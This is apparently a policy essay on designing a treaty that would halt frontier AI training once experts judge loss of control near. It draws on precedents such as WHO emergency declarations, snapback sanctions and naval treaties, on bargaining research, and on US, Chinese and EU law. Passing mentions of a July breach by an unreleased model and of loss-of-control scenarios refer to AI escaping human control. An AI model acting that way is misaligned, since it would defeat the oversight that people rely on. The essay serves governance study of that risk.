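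Guinea's Ebola outbreak became known in March 2014. In June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the epidemic was out of control. Margaret Chan, then WHO's Director-General, did not convene the expert committee until August. She declared an emergency on the 8th, about four and a half months after the first reports. More than 900 people had died by then. Internal emails that the Associated Press later published show that WHO officials worried in early summer that a declaration would anger the affected countries and hurt their economies. In 2015 an independent panel under Barbara Stocking severely criticised the delay.

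Critics had also accused the organisation of overreacting in 2009, when it declared an emergency over swine flu, which proved milder than many people had feared. This probably made officials more cautious in 2014, though nobody can measure by how much.

After the declaration, foreign governments sent far more money, medical staff and soldiers. Dozens of them also restricted travel from West Africa, against WHO's advice. These restrictions punished the countries that had reported cases, which probably made other countries less willing to report future outbreaks. An AI institute would face the same difficulty in getting laboratories to report their own failed tests.

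With COVID-19 the delay was shorter and the response worse. WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019. The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree. It met again a week later, and Tedros declared an emergency on 30 January. That was early by the standards of such decisions, with fewer than a hundred confirmed cases outside China. But many governments did little for the next several weeks, and an independent panel led by Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and Helen Clark later called February 2020 a lost month. The panel also thought that WHO could have declared the emergency a week sooner. That delay mattered less than governments' failure to act in the month after the declaration.

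In June 2024 the member states amended the Regulations to add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for diseases that are spreading widely, or at high risk of doing so, and that threaten to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for most states, but the United States had rejected them. The wording "at high risk" lets the Director-General act before a disease has spread widely, just as the word "near" would let an AI treaty take effect before control is lost. The recommendations are still not binding, even at the new level. The amendments mostly changed the trigger, which was probably not the only cause of the failures in February 2020.

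Of the existing triggers, those for epidemics require the judgement most like the one AI would require. The evidence is uncertain, the threat may be growing exponentially, and those with the best information have reasons to play it down. The similarity does not extend to the sacrifices involved in responding, because an emergency declaration leaves each government free to decide what to give up.

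### Sanctions that return unless the Council votes

In 2015 the UN Security Council endorsed the nuclear agreement with Iran in Resolution 2231 and lifted the sanctions in six earlier resolutions. Western governments wanted a way to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the agreement, without a Russian or Chinese veto, so the negotiators made their return the default. Any state that was party to the agreement could notify the Council that it believed another had seriously failed to meet its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, which any permanent member could veto. If it passed none, the sanctions returned.

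The United States tried to use this "snapback" in August 2020, although it had left the nuclear agreement two years earlier. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected that the United States was no longer a participant and had no right to start the process. The US government announced that the sanctions were back in force, but almost every other country ignored the announcement. The drafters had kept a veto from blocking the snapback, but it still failed because of the dispute over who could invoke it.

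Britain, France and Germany were still participants when they gave notice on 28 August 2025. Iran had been exceeding the agreement's limits since 2019, and the snapback rule was due to expire in October. On 19 September, a resolution to continue sanctions relief got four votes out of fifteen. A week later, a Russian and Chinese draft to allow six more months also got four. The sanctions returned 30 days after the notice, as the text provided.

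The European Union and Britain restored their own measures within days. Russia and China, two of the states that mattered most to Iran's trade, declared the Europeans' notice invalid and refused to recognise the old resolutions as in force. Iran said its new inspection arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency no longer applied. The automatic rule took effect on schedule, but it could not make every state accept the result as law.

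The reversed vote could be useful in an AI treaty. A halt might stay in force until the parties voted to lift it, so a single state could prolong a halt but not end one. However, the permanent members accepted the idea in 2015 for sanctions on another country, whereas the United States and China would be accepting it for their own companies. The Europeans also waited six years to give notice, hoping that diplomacy or the threat alone would be enough, although the procedure took only a month once they gave it.

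### A trigger that loosened limits

The Second London Naval Treaty, which Britain, France and the United States signed in March 1936, limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 14 inches. Japan had walked out of the talks. The signatories didn't want to be held to smaller ships if Japan built larger ones, so they included two clauses that could release them from the limits.

The 14-inch limit on guns would rise to 16 inches if any party to the older Washington naval treaty, in practice Japan or Italy, had not agreed to it by 1 April 1937. Japan did not agree, and the limit rose. No one had to estimate anything or persuade others that the condition had been met. The United States had designed its next battleships to take either gun, and switched to 16-inch guns. Britain had needed to order guns for its new ships well before the deadline, so those ships went to war with 14-inch guns.

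The release for size, usually called the escalator clause, let a party exceed the limits if a state outside the treaty had done so, but only as far as necessary and after notifying the other parties and consulting them for up to three months. In late 1937 the three governments heard rumours of giant Japanese ships. In February 1938 they asked Japan for an assurance that it was staying within the limits, and Japan refused. They treated the refusal as sufficient grounds, invoked the clause at the end of March, and agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons on 30 June.

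They were right to suspect Japan but misjudged the size of its ships. The *Yamato*, which Japan had secretly begun building in November 1937, displaced well over 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns.

This trigger let states build more, the opposite of what an AI alarm would do, but it is the precedent for the reciprocity condition. Two of its details seem worth copying. The parties could loosen their limits only by an agreed amount, at least on paper, and they treated a rival's silence as grounds for doing so, so that Japan couldn't hold them to the old limits by hiding its shipyards. The *Yamato* shows the weakness of both provisions. States that can't inspect a rival have to guess how much loosening is proportionate, and a government that expects the worst about a secret training run would probably guess high.

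### Numbers, judgement and votes

| Procedure | What sets it off | Takes effect unless someone stops it? | Time taken | What the acting states gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA oil sharing | A loss of at least 7% for the group, or more than 7% for one member | Yes, after a staff finding | Never activated; 24 days at most | Would have been oil and consumption |
| IEA stock releases | The members' judgement | No | 5½ months in 1990–91, 11 days in 2026 | Oil stored for emergencies |
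| Global health emergency | The Director-General's judgement | No | 4½ months for Ebola, one month for COVID-19 | Nothing the declaration required |
| Snapback, 2025 | A participant's complaint of serious non-performance | Yes | 30 days from notice, six years from the first breaches | Trade with Iran |
| Naval gun limit | Japan's failure to agree by a set date | Yes | None | Nothing, since the limit rose |
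| Naval tonnage limit | A rival building beyond the limits | No, a party had to invoke it | 3 months from notice | Nothing, since the limit rose |

The numerical trigger has the poorest record here, but I would be unfair to numbers to stop there.

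## Whether states sign more readily when the duty is conditional

The Observatory made its halt conditional partly because it thought more states would accept it that way. It was probably right about governments that consider the danger remote. But a government can sign because it never expects to have to stop training, and then the other parties learn very little from its signature.

### Why a dormant duty is easier to accept

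Suppose stopping frontier training would cost a country 100 units of income whenever it happened. A government that sees a 5% chance of ever reaching the trigger expects to lose 5 units by signing. One that sees a 60% chance expects to lose 60, but it also believes the treaty would help protect it against a likely disaster. As with Karnofsky's if-then commitments, the two governments can sign the same text without settling their disagreement about AI.

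The sceptical government's calculation holds only if the trigger rarely goes off by mistake. In the example with five institutes, letting any two call a halt produces a false alarm in about 8% of assessments. Over ten independent assessments made while danger is far off, the chance of at least one false alarm is 57%. A sceptical government that worked this out would expect to have to halt training, though perhaps briefly, and would hold out for a trigger that is harder to reach.

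Signing early is also attractive because nobody yet knows who will be ahead when the halt comes. Oran Young, a political scientist who studied environmental treaties, called this a "veil of uncertainty", a phrase from Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan's work on constitutions. People who can't tell how a rule will affect them tend to choose one that is fair to everybody.

Kolstad (2005) modelled this idea in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*. Two countries share a pollution problem, and each would gain between 0 and 1 from every unit of clean-up, with all values equally likely. Kolstad measures how hard agreement is by the payment a reluctant country would need to join the plan with the highest total benefit. If clean-up costs both countries the same, neither needs a payment before learning its true gain, because each expects to benefit. Once they learn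 their true gains, one country loses from the plan whenever the other's gain is more than 1.41 times its own, which happens 71% of the time. Waiting for better information therefore makes agreement harder.

States negotiating an AI treaty already have a fair idea of who would gain from a halt, because American companies lead and a halt would freeze developers in their current order on the day it began. A Chinese negotiator may fear being stuck in second place, and an American one may fear that a Chinese company will have caught up by then. Both outcomes are possible if the trigger is five years away, but if it is a month away, both sides can probably guess which one they will get.

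Kolstad also cites Richard Cooper, who studied a century of public health agreements and concluded the opposite, that countries are unlikely to cooperate systematically while the benefits are uncertain. The two findings are compatible, because countries agree more easily when they don't know which of them will gain, but less easily when they don't know whether any of them will. Governments considering an AI treaty face both kinds of uncertainty.

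Kolstad's model excludes contingent contracts, in which duties depend on how the uncertainty turns out. Kolstad wrote that such contracts would largely remove the bargaining problem but that political realities made them unlikely.

States more often deal with an uncertain future by keeping the commitment short or easy to revise. Barbara Koremenos, who studies treaty design, uses the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example. West Germany and Italy did not want to give up nuclear weapons permanently when they could not foresee the future, so the negotiators set a first term of 25 years. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. An AI treaty could work the same way, with a trigger that lapses after three years unless the parties renew it. However, as *Rational design in motion* (Thompson 2010) points out, research on treaty design has relied heavily on finished treaties, and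 these don't show how many governments refused to sign even on flexible terms.

### Why an easy signature may be worth little

States keep most of the treaties they sign, usually without anyone having to punish them. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) doubts that this is as encouraging as it sounds, because states mostly choose treaties that ask little of them. To correct for this, the paper measures a treaty's "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

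In their worked example, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to lower them. The deeper the cut, the more each country could gain by cheating, and the longer the other would have to retaliate to make cheating unprofitable. Two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot deter it on a cut of more than about 37%.

By this measure, the duty to halt has no depth while it is dormant, but on the day of the alarm it becomes one of the deepest obligations a state has ever accepted in peacetime. Ten years of perfect compliance before that day would be no evidence that the parties would halt, because the duty would not yet have required anything of them. A threat that had made them meet small obligations, such as sending in reports on time, would probably be much too weak to make them halt training.

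Fearon (1998) points out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states have to choose an agreement before they can enforce it, and they always have many possible versions to choose from, which suit some states better than others. If they expect the terms to bind them for a long time, it is worth holding out for good ones. So although a long future together makes a treaty easier to enforce, it can also make it slower to negotiate.

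Fearon models this as a waiting game, in which each side hopes that the other will give in. In the slowest version of the game, the chance of a deal within a year is

1 − e^(−λ), with λ = 2*ra*/*d*.

Here *r* is the annual rate at which leaders discount the future, *a* is how much more a side gains each year from the worse deal than from no deal, and *d* is how much more it gains from the better deal than from the worse one. In Fearon's example, *r* is 10%, *a* is 5 and *d* is 1, which gives a 63% chance of agreement within a year. If the leaders are more patient and *r* is 5%, the chance falls to 39%.

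*a* is small for a dormant treaty, because before the alarm the treaty gives its members little besides some reassurance. With *a* at 0.5 and the other numbers as in Fearon's example, the chance of a deal within a year is about 10%, and the average wait is ten years. So when both sides think the danger is far off, they lose little by accepting the duty, but they also lose little by delaying. They would argue over the trigger, the votes and the definition of frontier training, and neither would have much reason to give in first.

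Trade negotiators have behaved this way. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, they made the key concessions only when the American government's authority to negotiate was about to expire. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to yield on farm subsidies. The only natural deadline for a conditional AI treaty is the danger itself, and nobody knows when that will arrive.

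Fearon thinks negotiators usually have more trouble with bargaining than with the fear of cheating, but allows that this may be partly an illusion, because governments don't negotiate seriously if they expect that nobody could enforce a deal. During the 1950s, the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections because it expected inspectors to spy. Since neither side could check on the other, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, treated arms control talks mainly as a contest for public opinion. Serious bargaining began in the early 1960s over a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, which each side could detect by itself. By then, negotiators had been discussing a more ambitious ban on all tests for six years.

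If Fearon and Downs and colleagues are both right, governments that expect to obey a halt will fight over when it starts and who decides. If Washington and Beijing signed within a few weeks and hardly argued about the trigger, most likely at least one of them did not expect to honour the treaty. The Observatory's 2025 text is better than its 2024 text in this respect. Most of the 2025 duties start at once, so fewer governments might sign, but signing would be stronger evidence that a government expected to comply.

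### Experiments on avoiding a shared catastrophe

In principle, fear of the catastrophe could hold a treaty together without any other punishment, since a state that cheated would bring the disaster on itself too. Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, worked out that a treaty can coordinate states easily if they know exactly where the danger begins and avoiding it is worth much more than it costs. If they don't know where it begins, coordination typically collapses. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes no difference. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found the same pattern in the laboratory.

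Barrett and Dannenberg then tested how much uncertainty a group can tolerate, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). In Magdeburg, 500 students played in groups of ten. Each student had €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips for the group, with ten chips available at 10 cents each and ten at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Students first announced a non-binding group target and personal pledge, then decided once how many chips to buy.

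In one version, the group knew that it needed 150 chips to reach the threshold. If all ten members bought 15 chips, each went home with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody bought any. In the other versions, a computer drew the threshold at random from a range the students knew, after they had paid.

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
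|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

Cooperation broke down about where the theory had predicted. An expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and returns 5 cents, a net cost of 95 cents. If the threshold might lie anywhere in a range of *R* chips, one more chip lowers the chance of the loss by 1/*R* and saves the buyer €15/*R* on average. This saving exceeds the net cost only if the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips. A range of 145 to 155 is narrow enough, but 140 to 160 is too wide.

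Nobody can locate the point where people lose control of AI anywhere near that precisely. Taken literally, the experiment would suggest that fear of losing control cannot sustain a treaty.

However, the tolerable range grows in proportion to the loss. With a loss of €150, the limit would have been about 158 chips, and in theory even the widest range in the experiment would have been narrow enough. A government that believed it was risking human extinction should therefore tolerate a great deal of uncertainty about the threshold. Governments' beliefs about the size of the danger matter more than the experiment suggests, because the students had no reason to doubt that they would lose the €15.

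#### What an agreed trigger can and cannot do

Negotiators can set an exact trigger, such as two votes out of five, even if the point at which training becomes dangerous is uncertain. But in the experiment the loss began at the threshold, while a state that trains past a legal trigger may suffer no harm and might gain a valuable model. An exact trigger makes it clear when the parties have to stop, but gives them no new reason to do so. Where the natural threshold is too uncertain to deter anyone, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties between states, as in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries outside it.

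An alarm from the institutes would arrive during the race, after years of uncertainty. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports the experiment closest to this situation. In it, 240 people at an Australian university played in groups of six, each starting with $40. In each of ten rounds, players could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common account. If the account fell short of a threshold at the end, they lost 90% of what they had left.

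Some groups knew from the start that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

| What the group knew | Average total paid | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Warning: $84 to $156 | $109 | 40% |
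| Warning: $108 to $132 | $124 | 70% |

The narrow warning caused a burst of payments in the sixth round, while the wide one had little effect. With only ten groups of each kind, the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance. Most groups with a narrow warning also paid less than the $132 that would have made them completely safe, or only $22 a person.

For an AI treaty, this suggests that a vague alarm may be little better than no alarm. The British institute's hedged letter of November was closer to the wide warning, while a finding that named a model, a capability and a date would be more like the narrow one.

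These results may not carry over to governments. The students were equals who had just met and played for pocket money, and none of them had voters, generals or companies to satisfy. No student could gain power over the others by refusing to pay, whereas a state that keeps training during a halt might gain a decisive lead. But states can punish one another, which the ten students could not do, and an AI halt depends mostly on two countries, which may be easier to coordinate than ten people.

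More importantly, none of these experiments tested a conditional promise. Groups that got a warning had to decide afresh what to pay. To test the treaty's idea, researchers would have to let some groups vote in advance on a rule such as "if a warning comes, everyone pays $4 a round". They could then see whether more groups accept this rule than accept an immediate payment, and whether players keep to it once the warning comes.

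### Conditional climate pledges

Governments have made conditional promises about climate change, but these usually depended on what other countries did rather than on how near the danger was. In March 2007 the European Union's leaders promised to cut emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, or 30% below if other developed countries made comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately.

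The leaders did not define "comparable" or "adequately", and they named no outside body to decide whether the condition had been met. The Union repeated the offer after the 2009 Copenhagen summit, where the United States had offered to cut emissions by about 17% from their 2005 level, which was higher than the 1990 level. In 2010 the European Commission estimated that the recession had reduced the yearly cost of the 20% target from €70 billion to €48 billion, and that the 30% target would cost €81 billion. The offer did not persuade other countries to do much more. The Commission judged that they had not met the condition, and the Union never moved to 30%. Its emissions in 2020 were nevertheless about 30% below the 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic.

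Australia's pledge is more troubling for a conditional treaty, because an official body found that the condition had been met. The government had promised to cut emissions by 5% from their 2000 level by 2020 whatever other countries did, and by 15% or 25% if they did enough. In February 2014 the Climate Change Authority, an independent public agency, concluded that other countries had done enough for Australia to go beyond 5%. A new government, which wanted to abolish the Authority, kept the target at 5%.

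Both pledges were easy to make, and neither led to the larger cut. But they were political offers, and a ratified treaty would be harder to ignore. They also provide little evidence about duties triggered by a finding of danger. A European government that wanted to avoid the 30% target could always blame other countries for doing too little, which it could not do if the condition depended only on a finding about the climate. But Australia's ministers overrode the finding, and governments would be tempted to do the same under an AI treaty that left the final decision to each of them.

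### Who was willing to sign in 2026

The heads of the leading laboratories spent much of 2026 saying that they would slow down if their rivals did. The situation they describe differs slightly from a prisoner's dilemma, although Axios called it a classic one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best to carry on even if the other stops, whereas Anthropic expects that it would stop if others verifiably stopped. If every company meant that, all of them stopping would be as stable as all of them racing, and they would mainly need a way to stop at the same time. A treaty with good verification could provide that fairly easily. But a company that intended to carry on regardless would make the same offer, since it would gain if its rivals believed it.

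*Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by researchers at a Fudan University centre, points out that Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public three days before its June essay, a week after investors had valued it at $965 billion. Five days after the essay, it released a new leading model. The Fudan researchers suspect that talk of danger also advertises how capable the company's models are, and that a pause would protect its lead. They also doubt that China could verify a pause, because in May the Pentagon arranged to put eight American companies' AI systems on classified networks.

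None of this proves that Anthropic is insincere, and a university commentary is not Chinese government policy. But Fudan University's researchers go further and argue that no state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its own capabilities. They add that AI would pass through several generations while diplomats negotiated a pause. They mean this as an objection to a pause, but it also supports the Observatory's case for agreeing on the text early.

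Two days before Anthropic published its essay, the White House issued an order favoring voluntary partnerships with companies over compulsory checks. David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly the White House's AI chief, accused Anthropic of seeking government protection for its own position. The administration also has a financial reason for caution. Axios estimated in July that roughly 40% of the stock market depended on expectations about AI. If share prices fell on the news that a halt had become legally possible, signing the treaty would have an immediate cost, even if the halt never came.

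The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that by September, fear of catastrophe had moved AI to the top of the agenda for a meeting between the two presidents. Its full headline adds that they shouldn't be counted out either. By early December, neither government had signed a conditional or unconditional promise to slow or halt training.

Six governments, including those of France and Canada, and ten companies signed a much weaker text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised to warn each other of serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but they agreed on no deadlines and no shared limit on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

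The companies and governments that signed the Paris Call fit the argument of Downs and colleagues, since it requires little that they were unwilling to do anyway. The absence of the two most important states, the United States and China, is harder to explain by the weight of the obligations. A government may stay away from an undemanding agreement because it dislikes the hosts or expects the next version to require more. The Paris Call shows that light obligations alone aren't enough to bring these two states in, but it has no trigger, so it can't show whether they would prefer a conditional duty.

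### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress toward global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore.

The history of triggers gives this view some support. The industrial countries agreed to share oil only after the embargo of 1973, and the health regulations took their present form in 2005, two years after the SARS epidemic. *The politics of international regime formation* (Young, 1989) also argues that shocks help states reach agreement. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a convention requiring them to warn each other of nuclear accidents. That duty is conditional too, although sending a warning is a far lighter burden than closing a reactor.

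The July breach was a small test of the crisis view for AI. Within ten weeks it had helped to produce the employees' statement, the state lawmakers' letter and Amodei's plan, all of which would have seemed unlikely in the spring, but it did not produce a treaty. Believers in the crisis view can reply, perhaps rightly, that the breach did too little damage. But an incident bad enough to convince everyone might be irrecoverable, or might leave no time to negotiate, since even five months, which was fast for diplomats, would be slow for AI.

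Waiting for a crisis and preparing a conditional treaty can be combined. Diplomats could settle the text, the trigger and the voting rules now with whichever governments are willing, and leave the treaty open for others to sign when they are frightened enough. Fear would then only have to overcome their reluctance to sign, because the years of drafting would already be done.

A shock can also damage an existing agreement. Young mentions the treaty protecting the North Pacific fur seal. Seal numbers fell sharply in the 1980s, and many American animal rights advocates concluded that the treaty was inadequate. The United States then refused to ratify a protocol to extend it. With AI, the event that frightened the remaining states into signing would probably also trigger the halt. A government that joined that week would have to stop its companies' frontier training at once, so it would no longer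 be accepting the distant and uncertain duty that was supposed to make signing easy.

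## Ratifying obligations that do not yet apply

A government that signed the treaty during a crisis would not have to halt training immediately. The treaty would first need domestic approval and ratification by enough other states, and officials would need legal power to order companies to stop training. Governments could easily overlook this last requirement while the obligation does not yet apply. A state could belong to the treaty for years and find, when a halt is required, that none of its officials has the power to order one.

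### Senate consent and the ways around it

After signing a treaty, the American president sends it to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee holds hearings and may propose conditions. Approval requires a two-thirds vote, so 34 senators can block a treaty even if all 100 vote. Neither party has close to the 67 seats it would need to approve one alone.

The Senate can take weeks or decades to approve a treaty. It approved the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests in September 1963, seven weeks after the signing, and the New START arms treaty with Russia in 2010, eight and a half months after the signing. The Genocide Convention, which President Truman submitted in 1949, took 37 years. Even then, the Senate told the president not to ratify it until Congress had made genocide a federal crime, which took until 1988.

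Presidents make more than nine in ten international agreements without this vote, as executive agreements. Some rest on a law that Congress passes by simple majority in both houses. Richard Nixon took that route in 1972 for an interim agreement with the Soviet Union on missiles, and Congress approved it in about four months. Others rest only on the president's own powers, and those powers are weak against private companies:

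- In 1952 Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that the president could not do so without authority from Congress.
- In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court held that even a treaty with Senate approval may have no force inside the country until Congress passes a law to carry it out. The president can't supply the missing law by order.
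- In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required clear authorization from Congress before an agency takes a decision of vast economic importance. Stopping the country's largest training runs would surely be one.

In reply, the government's lawyers could cite a 1981 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the deal that ended the Iran hostage crisis, even though the deal cancelled court orders that American companies had won against Iranian property. But in that case, an emergency law covered part of what the president had done, and Congress had long tolerated the rest.

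A halt needs an act of Congress whichever way the president joins the treaty. The 1972 route is attractive because one law could approve the agreement and give officials the power to enforce it. The law would need a majority in the House and, in practice, usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Senators might resent losing their two-thirds vote on something this important, and some would probably call the agreement illegitimate when loss of control was judged to be near.

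### What American officials could stop today

The White House Accord of September 2026 gives the government no new power over training. Six AI companies signed it, and it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An auditor who thought a training run was getting out of hand could tell the company's board, and perhaps the government, but the Accord would only let the government ask the company to stop. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make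 the commitments binding.

Washington has more influence over releases. An executive order in June asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before releasing it (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The White House finished a testing framework in August but still had not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Even so, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, and the forced delay to GPT-5.6 suggests that the description fits. A company that sells to the government and needs its export licences has good reasons to wait when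 officials ask.

Officials could use the same pressure to try to halt a training run, and it might well work. But China could hardly rely on an unpublished framework, and a company that thought complying would ruin it could refuse and go to court.

#### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress in the first week of December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ on whether they would apply to training.

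| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Could the government block a release? | Could it halt training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed in September | No | No |
| June executive order | Voluntary, in effect | Not formally | No |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed by Lori Trahan | Yes | No such power reported |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff | Yes, since release needs approval | No such power reported |
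| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from three House members | Yes | Probably |

The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check models. MONITOR also uses independent checkers, but it would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without approval. As Hashim and colleagues describe the two bills, a company could apparently keep training a model that it was not allowed to release.

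The SAFE AI Act would go further and put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even internal use. The federal testing center could also require developers to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious input, so this wording clearly covers training. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. A halt would require a limit of zero, and a court would probably have to decide whether the word "limit" allows that.

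Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary would be able to issue emergency halting orders almost at once. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors describe this as a power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That power may not extend to stopping the training of a model's successor. The word "immediate" also sets a later threshold than "near", so if the institutes found that loss of control was probably a few months away, a company could argue that the emergency had not yet begun. A bill meant to carry out a conditional treaty would have to explicitly cover frontier training and accept the treaty finding as sufficient grounds for a halt.

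The "kill switch" bill that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July has a similar gap, since shutting down one model does not obviously stop a company from training the next. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) adds that the government could also restrict risky models.

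Other drafts also focus on release. In September, Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models and AI companies to have a duty of care (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Anthropic circulated its own draft. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this draft arguably makes it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market.

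Release is too late for a regulator to step in against loss of control, since the July attack came during testing, mostly from an unreleased model. Release is a more natural point for regulating public misuse, because it happens on a known date and the public can't misuse a model before then.

A decent argument against giving officials a standing power to halt training is that they could misuse it. A president could use a halting order to punish a company that had criticised the government. The Institute for Progress proposes 23 measures to prepare for automated AI research, but not this power, and one of its criteria is to avoid building a regulatory apparatus that officials are likely to misuse. I think this risk favours the conditional design, because a power that only an international finding can activate is harder to abuse than one that a Commerce Secretary can use at will. The institute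 also fears that a frightened public will demand crude measures, such as broad bans on data centers, which is a reason to write the law while people are calm.

All these bills have little time left, because the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not passed. A treaty, by contrast, stays before the Senate from one Congress to the next. The original FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. It then went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills got through committee during the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

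### China and the European Union

China's procedure is much shorter. The State Council, the country's cabinet, negotiates treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify them. The committee usually meets every two months and does not defy the Communist Party's leaders, so those leaders could have a treaty ratified within weeks. They can also delay ratification indefinitely, as with the nuclear test ban treaty, which China signed in 1996 and has never ratified.

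Chinese officials could probably stop a company more easily than American officials could. In November 2020, regulators halted the finance company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest ever, two days before trading was due to begin. But a power that depends so little on published law is hard for foreigners to check, so the other parties may still want China to pass a specific statute.

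In the European Union, the Council, which represents the member governments, authorizes treaty negotiations and concludes the treaty, normally with the European Parliament's consent. If a treaty also covers matters that belong to the member states, all 27 usually have to ratify it too. National security is one of those matters, so a halt that applied to military models would almost certainly need ratification by every member state. The EU's trade agreement with Canada, signed in 2016, still lacked several national ratifications in 2025, but most of it has applied provisionally since 2017. An AI treaty could also be applied provisionally.

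### How long states take

The wait between opening a treaty for signature and its entry into force varies enormously, as a few well-known examples show.

| Treaty | Opened for signature | Wait | What entry into force required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early notification of nuclear accidents | 1986 | 1 month | Any 3 states |
| Atmospheric nuclear test ban | 1963 | 2 months | Britain, the Soviet Union and the US |
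| Paris Agreement on climate | 2016 | 6 months | 55 parties with 55% of emissions |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1987 | 15 months | 11 states with two thirds of consumption |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | 20 months | 3 named states and 40 others |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | 4 years 3 months | 65 states |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate | 1998 | 6 years 11 months | 55 parties, including 55% of rich countries' emissions |
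| Law of the Sea Convention | 1982 | 11 years 11 months | 60 states |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1996 | 30 years so far | 44 named states |

The median wait between signing and entry into force is 20 months. This is only a rough guide, because these are famous treaties rather than a random sample, but 20 months is a long wait for an AI treaty. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks leading models can complete, measured in human working time, was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, task length would grow nearly fifty-fold in 20 months. A trigger that looked cautious at signing might be out of date before the treaty took effect.

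The number of ratifications required explains only part of the difference. The Paris Agreement and the Law of the Sea Convention needed about the same number. But industrial countries disliked the convention's rules on seabed mining, while many governments wanted the Paris Agreement in force before the American election of November 2016.

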